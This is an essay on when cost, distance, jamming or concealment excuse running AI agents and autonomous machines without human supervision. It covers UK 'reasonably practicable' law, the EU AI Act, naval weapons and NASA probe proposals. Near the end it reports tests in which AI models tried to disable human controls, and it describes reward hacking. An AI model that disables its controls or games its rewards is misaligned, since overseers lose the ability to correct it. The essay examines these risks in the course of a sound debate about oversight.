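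The philosopher David Wiens objects that money and people are finite, so there are hard limits on what they can achieve. He has a point. Watching a billion AI agents around the clock, with one person on each agent at all times, would take 4.2 billion people working 40 hours a week. The world's entire workforce is about 3.7 billion, so no budget would be large enough.

Silva accepts that some economic limits are hard but points out that others can be soft. He also argues that feasibility depends on who is acting, since what limits one actor may not limit another. A single employee responsible for a thousand agents cannot watch them all, but the people who decided to run that many could have run fewer.

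### Does cost cancel a duty?

Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A high cost can outweigh a duty but usually doesn't cancel it. Van Ackeren and Kühler (2015), in *Ethics on Edge?*, give the example of someone who promised to meet a friend but stops on the way to help the victim of a car accident. The duty to help outweighs the promise without cancelling it, so the friend should at least get an explanation later.

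Similarly, a company that has good reason not to pay for supervision may still owe the people it puts at risk an explanation, and compensation if they are harmed. It should also reconsider when supervision gets cheaper. Controllers have no such duties while a spacecraft is behind a planet and they cannot reach it, though the mission's planners might.

Some arguments blur the difference between a high price and impossibility. Cullity (2015), in *Demandingness, “Ought”, and Self-Shaping*, sets out a common argument that most people have no duty to make severe sacrifices, because they cannot make them and people ought to do only what they can do. A company that "cannot afford" supervision may be reasoning in the same way, and whether the argument works then depends on what "cannot" means.

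Serious arguments support treating an extreme sacrifice like an impossibility. Van Ackeren and Kühler discuss a student who misses an appointment because a truck has hit him and broken both his legs. We would say he could not come, even if he could have dragged himself there in time. Some philosophers think "ought implies can" is a principle of fairness. On their view, it is unfair to demand either the impossible or a terrible sacrifice, so impossibility could be just the extreme end of a scale of difficulty. More commonly, philosophers think the principle follows from the meaning of "ought", which makes the size of the sacrifice a separate matter.

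The distinction between impossible and too expensive is useful for supervision on either view, because the two excuses need different evidence. Anyone can check the distance to Mars or see that the student's legs are broken. But outsiders can't see what supervision would cost a company or how many accidents it would prevent, so a company that says supervision is too expensive should have to show its figures.

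People can also make something impossible for themselves. In an example that Brennan and Southwood discuss, Adams promises to meet Brown at six, but at five he goes to a film 65 minutes away. He can no longer keep his promise, but it would be odd if that excused him. Brennan and Southwood separate what a person ought to do from how that person ought to think about what they do, and argue that feasibility limits the second much less than the first. Adams could therefore still have reason to feel guilty. Other philosophers say that Adams broke his duty at the moment he made it impossible to fulfil. On that view, if a machine goes wrong at two in the morning with nobody on duty, its owner failed earlier, by drawing up a rota that left that hour uncovered.

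### What British law counts as too expensive

After a section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a man named Edwards, English courts had to decide how far the cost of a safety measure excuses a failure to take it. Mine owners had to secure the roof and sides of every underground roadway, and could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a note on the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

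The Court of Appeal ruled in 1949 that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". An owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may skip the precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, still uses this definition. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

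An employer may therefore have to pay for a precaution that costs more than it is worth on an ordinary comparison. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views by an association of pipeline operators, expresses this as a ratio. The employer can skip the precaution if

cost / benefit > *F*

where *F* is a "disproportion factor" greater than 1. The simple rule for pricing reviews effectively sets *F* at 1.

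HSE has no formula for *F*, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that date from 1987. They use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they use 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high.

#### A worked example

Suppose a British quarry runs driverless trucks at night near a few workers. Its owner is considering paying someone to watch the trucks by video and stop them if necessary. All of these figures are invented:

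- Having someone on duty every night costs £120,000 a year.
- Without a supervisor, the trucks would kill one worker every 25 years on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, that comes to £80,000 a year. Injuries add another £20,000.
- Crashes also do £40,000 of damage to the trucks each year.
- A supervisor would prevent half of all this.

The safety benefit is half of £100,000, or £50,000 a year. The supervisor also prevents £20,000 in damage, which HSE would subtract from the cost, leaving a net cost of £100,000, twice the benefit. A company that only compared the two would not hire the supervisor, but with a factor of 3 the quarry has to, because the cost is less than three times the benefit.

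The answer depends heavily on what share of the accidents the supervisor would prevent. If it were only a quarter, the benefit would be £25,000 and the remaining cost £110,000, a ratio of 4.4, and the quarry could refuse. The break-even point is about 35 per cent. HSE expects employers to test their assumptions in this way, particularly when they use a calculation to show that a precaution is not reasonably practicable. It does not accept a calculation as the only argument, or as a reason to avoid established good practice. British inspectors also do not consider whether a particular company can afford the precaution. If the quarry must have a supervisor and cannot pay for one, it should not run the trucks at night.

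A watcher for every robotaxi would probably cost too much even under the most demanding version of this test. At the lower estimate of $2 a mile, a perfect watcher would cost about 125 times the value of the deaths prevented, if Waymo's 90 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes also holds for fatal ones. Counting prevented injuries would lower the ratio, but the total benefit would have to be more than twelve times the value of the deaths prevented to bring it down to 10. The price is therefore high enough to excuse the company, although supervision remains possible.

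This standard is harder to apply than it looks from the numbers. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, reported that the industry is inconsistent in how it tests what is reasonably practicable. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation as part of its nuclear reforms, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some promised clarifications of how regulators define risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September 2026.

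### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk AI systems to be commensurate with their risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so a system's autonomy does not exempt it from oversight. The article does not use a cost ratio or list cost as a factor, but cost may come in indirectly through two qualifiers. Developers have to build oversight measures into a system "when technically feasible", and give overseers the means to understand and stop it "as appropriate and proportionate".

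In one case the Act sets the minimum number of people a user must pay to check a system's output. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

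Until regulators and courts interpret Article 14, nobody can say exactly how much a company must spend. The article is clearer than the British test that a system's design must allow people to oversee it, but less clear about who has to justify not spending.

### If a rival does not pay

A firm that pays for supervision may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human approval may lose a battle. In *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for Australia's defence department, Pilling (2015) notes that faster warfare can leave humans as "the weakest link". "Costly" seems too weak a word for supervision that leads to bankruptcy or defeat.

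Suppose supervision would cost a delivery firm £2 million a year. If only that firm paid for it, the firm would have to raise its prices and would lose another £6 million in profit to a cheaper rival. Its total loss would be £8 million, three-quarters of it because the rival did not have to pay. If a law made both firms pay for supervision, neither could undercut the other by avoiding the expense, and each would lose at most £2 million.

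The philosophers' distinction between one's own motives and other people's applies here. Each firm can truthfully say that its rival's behaviour constrains it, but the firms together cannot say this, because the only obstacle is their own unwillingness. A regulator can remove that obstacle, as the EU did when it required every firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its orders at once.

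The objection is stronger in war because armies have no regulator above them. Governments can make treaties, but a software update could turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one, and inspectors might never know. Sparrow and Lucas (2016) write in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* that supervision is more feasible for uncrewed surface boats than for submersibles, but that powerful military and economic pressures still favour boats that can operate without it. They compare the dispute over armed autonomous vessels to the earlier one over submarines, which countries eventually accepted, and suspect that these vessels will be accepted too.

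The law of naval war restricts some weapons that act without supervision. It prohibits drifting mines unless they disarm themselves within an hour, because such mines endanger all shipping. But Sparrow and Lucas point out that CAPTOR, an American weapon in use since 1979, has drawn little international protest. It sits on a mooring, listens for enemy submarines and fires a torpedo at them without human approval. They add that it had never killed a civilian, and that opinion might change quickly if such a weapon did.

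Countries also share a reason for restraint. Pilling reports concerns that autonomous weapons could lead to sudden and unexpected escalation. If both sides stop waiting for human approval, neither gains a speed advantage, and both are more likely to end up in a war that nobody decided to start.

Rivalry can therefore make supervision too great a disadvantage for one firm or army to accept alone. Supervision is still possible in principle, because an agreement between rivals would reduce that disadvantage, whereas no agreement could make a signal travel faster. But a commander who has to decide today cannot rely on an agreement that nobody can enforce.

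### If a message gives the machine away

Even when a submersible's communication link works and is not jammed, using it is dangerous because a message may reveal where the submersible is. Sparrow and Lucas call a submersible's presence and location two of its most vital secrets, and conclude that an uncrewed submersible must be able to operate autonomously to be effective.

They consider a compromise in which the vessel asks a person only when the risk of attacking the wrong target exceeds a set threshold. But judging that risk may be no easier than identifying the target, and the vessel still has to transmit.

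Sparrow and Lucas also describe an argument that having no crew on board strengthens the duty to supervise. The *San Remo Manual*, a guide to the law of naval war, requires forces to take "all feasible precautions" to limit harm to civilians. Whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the danger to the people taking it. An uncrewed vessel puts no crew in danger, so it might have to use active sonar, surface, or wait for a person to authorise an attack, even at the risk of its destruction. On the strongest version of this argument, fully autonomous attacks would be unethical.

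They give two replies. One is that a precaution likely to destroy the vessel is not really feasible, because the vessel has military value. The other is that people elsewhere may depend on the vessel, so losing it could lead to deaths even though it has no crew.

Invented numbers show how much depends on the second reply. Suppose a submersible worth $50 million has found a target that has a 2 per cent chance of being a ferry with 300 people on board. A person would recognise the mistake half the time, so asking saves three lives on average. But the message has a 10 per cent chance of leading the enemy to destroy the submersible, an average loss of $5 million. If only the machine is at stake, staying silent makes sense only to someone who values a life at less than about $1.7 million. Now suppose 30 friendly sailors would die if the submersible were lost. The 10 per cent risk then also means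 an average loss of three lives, and it is no longer clear that the submersible should ask.

Vessels that must stay hidden can also be supervised to some extent. A submersible near the surface can receive very low-frequency radio without transmitting anything, so commanders can still tell it to stop or to leave an area. But they can't see what it has detected, so they can't judge a particular target. If the vessel attacks only after receiving permission, it won't attack when it hears nothing, though it may miss its chance. Commands can also travel by cable. Navies steer some torpedoes through a wire that runs back to the submarine, much as soldiers in Ukraine fly drones on optical fibre.

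In most cases, then, concealment makes supervision expensive rather than impossible, although the loss may be a vessel or lives instead of money. The exception is when the enemy would destroy the machine before an answer could arrive. Transmitting would then not let a person supervise it, so the machine is in effect out of contact.

### If nobody can judge the action

A supervisor with a good link to the system, plenty of time and good pay may still be unable to tell whether an action is safe. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) that no single person can understand all of a complex system's sensors, data, code and machinery, let alone intervene meaningfully.

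Their own example suggests that a supervisor can sometimes manage with less knowledge. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, had 30 minutes to decide whether warnings of a nuclear attack were real. He correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov did not know what had gone wrong, but the system reported only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve many more. A supervisor has to judge whether an action makes sense, which may not require knowing how the machine arrived at it. A team can also know more than any one person.

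When people lack the knowledge, an organization can often buy it. Brennan and Southwood say it is infeasible for someone without medical training to perform a delicate brain operation, but a hospital can train or hire surgeons. Advanced programmers caught far more of a coding agent's hidden errors than beginners did, so a company can improve its reviews by choosing more skilled reviewers. It can also pay for tests, simulations and clearer explanations, or give people longer to study each decision.

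People may run out of time before they understand enough to decide. If engineers need a week to work out whether a proposed change to a power grid is safe, and the grid will fail in an hour, they are too slow, even if they could press the stop button in a second. Loop time includes the time a person needs to decide, which should mean the time needed to decide competently.

The hardest case is an action that nobody could judge however long they studied it. Suppose an AI system proposes releasing a modified microbe to clean a polluted lake. Ecologists can test it in tanks for several years, which is slow and expensive but possible. But if the microbe might behave differently in a whole lake, and only releasing it could show how, more reviewers and more years would not help. The reviewers would still be about as likely to reject a good proposal as a bad one.

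In a fourth situation, the link works and there is plenty of time, but no amount of money would let a person make an informed choice. This seems to be rare so far, because somebody with more skill, time or evidence could have caught most of the failures that people miss today. It may become more common as AI systems surpass human experts in more fields, though some of their results will still be easy to check. For example, it is much easier to check the factors of a large number by multiplying them than to find them.

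Before anyone discusses price, the test for telling the situations apart must therefore also establish whether any available person or team, with the right training and tools, could judge the action in the time there is. If so, the only remaining obstacle is the cost of providing them. If not, a person's approval adds almost no protection, and a company should not present it as supervision.

People still have some control in this fourth situation, unlike a controller who has lost contact with a spacecraft. They can refuse any action they do not understand, limit what the system may do, or use a simpler system whose actions they can judge. Carnegie Council's essay likewise recommends asking whether automation is the right choice. Refusing might leave the lake polluted for longer, but people can weigh that harm even when they cannot judge the microbe.

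## Do remote and extreme settings justify unsupervised agents?

Refusing to use a machine that nobody can supervise has a price too, because the work it would have done stays undone. The argument from extreme settings starts from that price. In its strongest form it runs:

1. Some valuable tasks lie where no person can supervise the machine that does them.
2. Only an unsupervised agent can do those tasks.
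3. So people should build unsupervised agents.

### Who makes the argument

The most detailed version of this argument comes from a team at a 2018 workshop on autonomy in space science, in a report published by NASA (2023). The team considered probes for Europa, a moon of Jupiter, and Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, which both have oceans beneath their ice. One probe, a "cryobot", would melt and drill down to the water. Another would climb down a crevasse on Enceladus against the upward push of a vapour plume. The team wrote that conditions on these moons "prohibit human-in-the-loop control", and that a probe might not be able to stop and wait for instructions, as a car can by pulling over.

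The workshop report is not agency policy, but NASA itself expects the first landers on such moons to need "a high degree of onboard autonomy" because of the long delays and blackouts, the harsh surface and the short battery life.

Military writers make a similar case about jamming. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that most drones become useless once an enemy cuts their communications link. It concludes that militaries will need machines that can work out how to achieve a commander's goal, including how to find and strike a target.

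Some roboticists agree. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals from different companies for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One described a mission where the lag was an hour or more and operations lasted only a few minutes, so "everything has to be done autonomously".

These people all discuss particular machines in particular places. None of them concludes that agents in offices or cities should run unsupervised, and anyone who draws that conclusion from their examples is making an inference of their own.

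### Is supervision really impossible there?

In some of these cases, people are too slow to supervise the agent. The crevasse explorer on Enceladus would have to brace itself against a plume whose force varies, and it could not wait the hours that a reply from Earth takes to arrive. No relay would shorten that delay, so people would have to travel to Saturn to respond in time.

People could supervise the proposed Europa lander only part of the time. Wagner (2023) gives the communication delay as 45 minutes and says that the moon's orbit would cut the lander off for 42 hours in every 84. Its battery could not be recharged and would last about 30 days. During a blackout, people could not respond to a fault that needed an answer within a day.

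For the other half of the time, people could supervise many of the lander's decisions. A signal would take about an hour and a half to go to Europa and back. If people needed six hours to decide, each exchange would take 7.5 hours, and more than 40 exchanges would fit into the mission. The lander could therefore get instructions more often than Perseverance gets a new plan. But if the lander did nothing while it waited, each exchange would use up about 1 per cent of its life, leaving less time for science. People could reduce this loss by giving the lander other work to do while it waited, or by doing much of their thinking during the blackouts.

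One of the five professionals used "impossible" in a different sense, saying that without automation a large fleet of spacecraft would need thousands of people coordinating with each other. That may well be a bad way to run a fleet, but the difficulty comes from staffing and from how many spacecraft the owner launches, which puts this case in the same category as the robotaxis.

| Case | Why people cannot step in | What might change that |
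|---|---|---|
| Crevasse explorer on Enceladus | Too slow | Nothing practical |
| Lander on Europa | No link for half the time, otherwise costly | A relay satellite, a longer-lasting battery |
| Drone under jamming | No link | Optical fibre, within its range |
| Fleet of thousands of spacecraft | Mostly costly | More staff or fewer spacecraft |
| Software agent in an office | Mostly costly | Pausing for an answer |

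People could also leave the task undone or do it later. The ocean under Europa's ice will still be there in fifty years, when probes may be easier to test and relays cheaper. Waiting to explore it would deprive a generation of scientists of what they might have learned. That is a real loss, but it would not hurt anyone, whereas an army under attack cannot put off its defense.

These examples came from workshop teams that NASA had urged to think of bold missions that autonomous technology would make possible, so naturally the missions needed autonomy. The teams' reports are good evidence that such missions exist, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of worthwhile missions need autonomy.

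### What kind of agent does the task need?

The second premise can mean that a machine is unsupervised for a few hours while it does a job people have defined, or that an unsupervised machine decides for itself what to do. The examples support the first meaning much better.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a scale of autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. At level 1, a system achieves objectives that people have set. At level 2, it can also adapt to changes in its environment. At level 3, it develops its own objectives.

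The machines proposed for these missions would be level 2. According to *Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission* (2024), the lander would have a "well-defined set of actions" to perform, despite the blackouts. The lander's software would decide when to perform them and what to do if one failed. The workshop team's probes would do more, but the functions it lists are still tasks such as steering round rocks in the ice, managing heat and power, and choosing when to take a measurement. People would give the crevasse explorer "high-level goals", and it would plan its activities to meet them. The cryobot would trail a tether or leave small radio relays in the ice behind it so that it could keep reporting to the surface and, through the lander, to Earth.

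Defenders of broader autonomy can fairly reply that limits set in advance work best when engineers can describe the situations a machine will meet, which they cannot do here. The workshop team reported little agreement among scientists about what lies beneath Europa's surface. It doubted that any fixed set of behaviours would be enough, and wanted a probe that keeps learning and, unlike a Mars rover, keeps making progress instead of stopping when something goes wrong.

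That is a strong case for letting the probe choose its own methods, but a weaker one for letting it choose its aims. Even without knowing what the ice contains, engineers can decide that the probe should go down, how much power it may use, and when it should stop trying. The team's own list includes entering a safe mode when the cryobot meets a high-risk event, so even this probe would sometimes stop. A cryobot can also do very little harm. It cannot injure bystanders or spend anyone's money, though it can ruin the mission and, if badly sterilised, could contaminate the ocean.

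People who build machines for extreme places do not seem to treat distance as a reason to make them fully autonomous. The professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed expected people to keep setting high-level objectives even as autonomy increased. One planned to rely heavily on human control for a new machine's first mission and use the data to automate later ones. Another described pressure on very expensive missions to "minimize autonomy to what is strictly necessary", because developing it can cost more than it saves.

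Weapons are a harder case because what a machine is allowed to do matters as much as who sets its goal. A drone whose commander sets its objective may be no more autonomous on the three-level scale than a cryobot, but its choice of method includes choosing whom to kill. Adewumi and colleagues recognise this, and consider level 2 weapons without human oversight dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence.

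*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail, but adds that the weaknesses of current AI models are most dangerous in those conditions. It recommends that Congress require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job by itself, so the military version of the second premise depends on technology that armies hope to have.

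An article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy describes a more limited design. As the link or the sensors get worse, the software reduces what the weapon is allowed to do. When one reading improves, the weapon should not get all its permissions back at once, because an enemy may be able to manipulate the recovery, for example by letting a jammed link return for a few seconds.

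### Does permission for one place extend to another?

Suppose the first two premises hold for a probe on Enceladus. The third still does not follow for agents in general, because the alternatives are different elsewhere. Running an agent unsupervised makes sense if

*B*<sub>u</sub> − *H*<sub>u</sub> > max(0, *B*<sub>s</sub> − *H*<sub>s</sub> − *c*)

where *B*<sub>u</sub> and *H*<sub>u</sub> are the benefit and the expected harm without supervision, *B*<sub>s</sub> and *H*<sub>s</sub> are the same quantities with it, and *c* is what supervision costs. The zero stands for leaving the task undone. Where supervision is impossible, the second option in the brackets disappears, and the agent only has to be better than nothing.

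An office agent might do work worth $1,000 a day and cause an average of $300 of harm a day when nobody supervises it. Using it is $700 a day better than having no agent, so it would pass the test for Enceladus. But if a supervisor costs $150 a day and reduces the harm to $100, the supervised agent is worth $750 a day, and the office should pay for the supervisor. If the supervisor cost $250 a day, the office would do better without one. That decision would be reasonable, but it would be based on the office's own figures rather than on the Enceladus example.

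Evidence that a machine is safe in one setting does not easily carry over to another either. In a summary of the same workshop, NASA warns that many assumptions behind commercial autonomous systems on Earth may not hold in space, where temperatures, radiation and limits on weight and power are so different. Likewise, years of safe drilling on an empty moon would be little evidence of how an agent would behave on Earth around customers, competitors and thieves.

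At present, technology for autonomous agents mostly moves from everyday industries to extreme settings, though someone could argue that building agents for extreme places will produce software that is useful everywhere. The workshop team wanted NASA to borrow from industries with far more money, and mentioned the methods that developers use to certify self-driving cars. Companies would be building autonomous agents for cities and offices even if nobody wanted to explore Europa, so space exploration cannot be the main justification for them.

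### The ticking bomb

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether police may torture a captured terrorist who won't say where in a city he has hidden a bomb, if doing so would save hundreds of lives. This is another exceptional case that people use to defend a general practice.

The American philosopher Henry Shue wrote in 1978 that he could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this one, but he also warned that artificial cases make bad ethics. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he explained what makes the example artificial. It adds convenient features that real cases lack, since the police have the right man, he tells the truth promptly, and the emergency is a rare one. It also leaves out inconvenient features, above all the organisation that would have to recruit and train torturers and keep them in practice, and that would stay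 active between emergencies.

Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, argues that the ticking-bomb example shifts the burden of proof from the advocate of torture to the opponent. Once the opponent admits that she would allow torture in this one case, she can no longer say that she objects on principle, and all that remains is "haggling about the price". In *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele similarly argues that the discussion moves from whether torture is ever justified to how serious the consequences must be, and that in a war on terrorism they can always seem serious enough.

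Luban also objects that real decisions are about practices. Officials write policies that interrogators carry out. The person who decides whether a case is a genuine emergency is rarely the one in the interrogation room, and superiors prefer not to know the details. He reports that by the time Israel's Supreme Court withdrew its earlier consent to milder forms of torture in 1999, interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives.

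Much of this applies to the argument from extreme settings. The imagined probe has no link to Earth, a valuable task and software that works, but a real project has to establish each of these. The example also invites the same concession, because someone who says that AI agents should always have a supervisor has to admit that a probe on Enceladus cannot have one, and may then end up discussing how inconvenient supervision must be before a company can drop it. As with torture, the organisation that declares an emergency is often the one that wants the exception, and a company that says supervision is impossible usually saves money if people believe it.

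The comparison fails in two respects. First, machines do get cut off from people, regularly and predictably. Luban does not call the ticking bomb wholly unreal, and he discusses a bomb-maker whom the Philippine police tortured in 1995 and whose information helped to stop a plot against eleven airliners. But the police tortured him for weeks without knowing that the plot existed, so they could not have cited it to justify the torture. Engineers, by contrast, know Europa's distance and orbit before they design the lander, and anyone can check these figures.

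The second is that torture wrongs its victim even when it succeeds, whereas a probe that steers itself through ice wrongs nobody. The objection to unsupervised agents is mostly about risk, so critics can accept them where the risk is small without giving up a principle. Accepting the Enceladus case therefore weakens their position much less than accepting the bomb case weakens the position of an opponent of torture.

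The parallel is closest for weapons. The people at risk have not consented, and jamming is supposed to be the exceptional circumstance that justifies letting a drone choose its targets. But armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones every day, so an exception for jamming could soon cover most of the war.

### What defenders can say in reply

Several real cases count against an absolute ban on unsupervised operation, and any one of them is enough to refute it. Nobody could have supervised Perseverance's landing on Mars as it happened, so such a ban would have prohibited it, yet few people would say that NASA should not have attempted it.

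But few of the published proposals go that far. Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents that write and run code beyond preset limits. Adewumi and colleagues oppose systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight, not autonomous AI as such. A landing system does neither of these things, so it is not a counterexample to either proposal.

Defenders of unsupervised agents can also argue, correctly, that cost is a legitimate reason not to have people watch them. Suppose a company has $10 million a year to spend on safety. Spending it on watchers would prevent two deaths a year, and spending it on better sensors would prevent five. A rule that forced the company to hire the watchers would therefore lead to three more deaths a year. This argument works only if the company does buy the sensors, and defenders have to give the figures. It also doesn't depend on remote settings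 such as space, because it would be just as strong if every machine had a perfect communications link.

Human review can also make outcomes worse. One professional told Smith and colleagues that his or her company let people abort an operation, to increase trust in the system, although aborting at the wrong moment could put the whole operation at higher risk. Another did not want operators "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. The five interviewees, most of them managers or executives, were giving opinions and did not measure how often operators make such mistakes. But the effect is easy to illustrate with invented numbers.

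Suppose one docking in a thousand would destroy a $100 million spacecraft unless someone stopped it. A supervisor who stops 80 per cent of these bad dockings prevents an average of $80,000 of damage per docking. But the supervisor also aborts one good docking in a hundred, and a late abort does $10 million of damage on average, which adds about $100,000 of damage per docking. The spacecraft therefore suffers less damage on average without the supervisor.

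One remedy is to let the supervisor abort only at a planned pause before the final approach, when a false alarm might cost $1 million instead of $10 million. Even if only half of the bad dockings are recognisable that early, the supervisor would save $50,000 and cost about $10,000. Smith and colleagues similarly recommend having people check a system's decisions but limiting direct intervention to situations that need it. Bad timing justifies removing a veto only when the veto can't be moved to a better moment.

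Finally, delay and abandoned missions do harm, and the people harmed may be easy to overlook. If a tunnel collapses behind a rescue robot and trapped miners ahead of it have six hours of air, they could die if the robot stops and waits for contact. Its owners should let it keep searching, and would deserve blame if they had not prepared it to do so, but they would not need to let it decide whether rescuing miners was worthwhile.

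### The case for a ban

Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments against full autonomy. Several, such as those about job losses and discrimination, have little to do with remote settings like a cryobot's mission on Europa. Their arguments about goals are more relevant. They cite tests in which AI models, when strongly pushed to pursue a goal, tried to disable human controls. They also discuss reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted. For example, a probe rewarded for each sample might learn to collect whatever is easiest to reach. On Earth someone might notice within a day, but nobody could correct the probe during a long communications blackout.

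These arguments count against giving a machine wide discretion where nobody can reach it. Distance makes autonomy more necessary but also makes its failures harder to repair, so distance is a better reason for narrow autonomy than for broad autonomy.

Adewumi and colleagues answer six counterarguments. The one closest to the argument from extreme settings is that people are a bottleneck and society would advance faster without them in the loop. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and deprive them of their autonomy and sense of value. This is a fair point about the people who lose their role, but it does not address the delay for a patient who would otherwise have received a treatment a year earlier.

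The other five are that developers can make AI friendly to humanity, that safety protocols are enough, that agents will cooperate with people, that a truly autonomous agent would be ethical, and that full autonomy is unattainable. Neither this list nor the opposing views that Mitchell and colleagues consider include places that nobody can reach. The two best-known papers for a ban therefore omit the example that their opponents would find most useful. Both could address it without much trouble by stating that the ban would not cover a probe with goals and limits set by people.

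Adewumi and colleagues leave developers and other stakeholders to decide how to provide oversight in each use case. For a Europa lander, that could mean testing beforehand, fixed objectives, and a review each time contact returns. But this discretion also lets a developer who finds supervision expensive decide that very little is feasible.

### Who has to prove what

Most of the examples that people might offer to justify unsupervised agents involve supervision that is expensive, not impossible. For large fleets, office software and most robotaxi decisions, someone could pay for a person to act in time. Supervision is impossible for the crevasse explorer, the landing on Mars and the cut-off rescue robot, so these cases are counterexamples to the claim that unsupervised agents are never justified.

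The distinction also lets critics avoid the trap that Luban describes. A critic can accept the Enceladus probe and still ask the next developer to show that supervision is impossible, because facts specific to Enceladus settled the first case. The developer chose the design and holds the figures, so it should have to state, for each unsupervised decision, the available time, the loop time, the price of any change that would let a person act in time, and the loss if nobody did the task. The Europa lander's designers could work out most of this from Europa's orbit and the size of the battery. A robotaxi company would have to disclose how often its cars request help.

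If a developer provides good answers, critics have to show that the machine's risks outweigh what people would lose without it. It isn't enough to point out that nobody can supervise it. Critics would probably fail to make that case against a probe under the ice of an uninhabited moon, but an army that wants to use a drone that picks its own targets over a town would have much more to explain.
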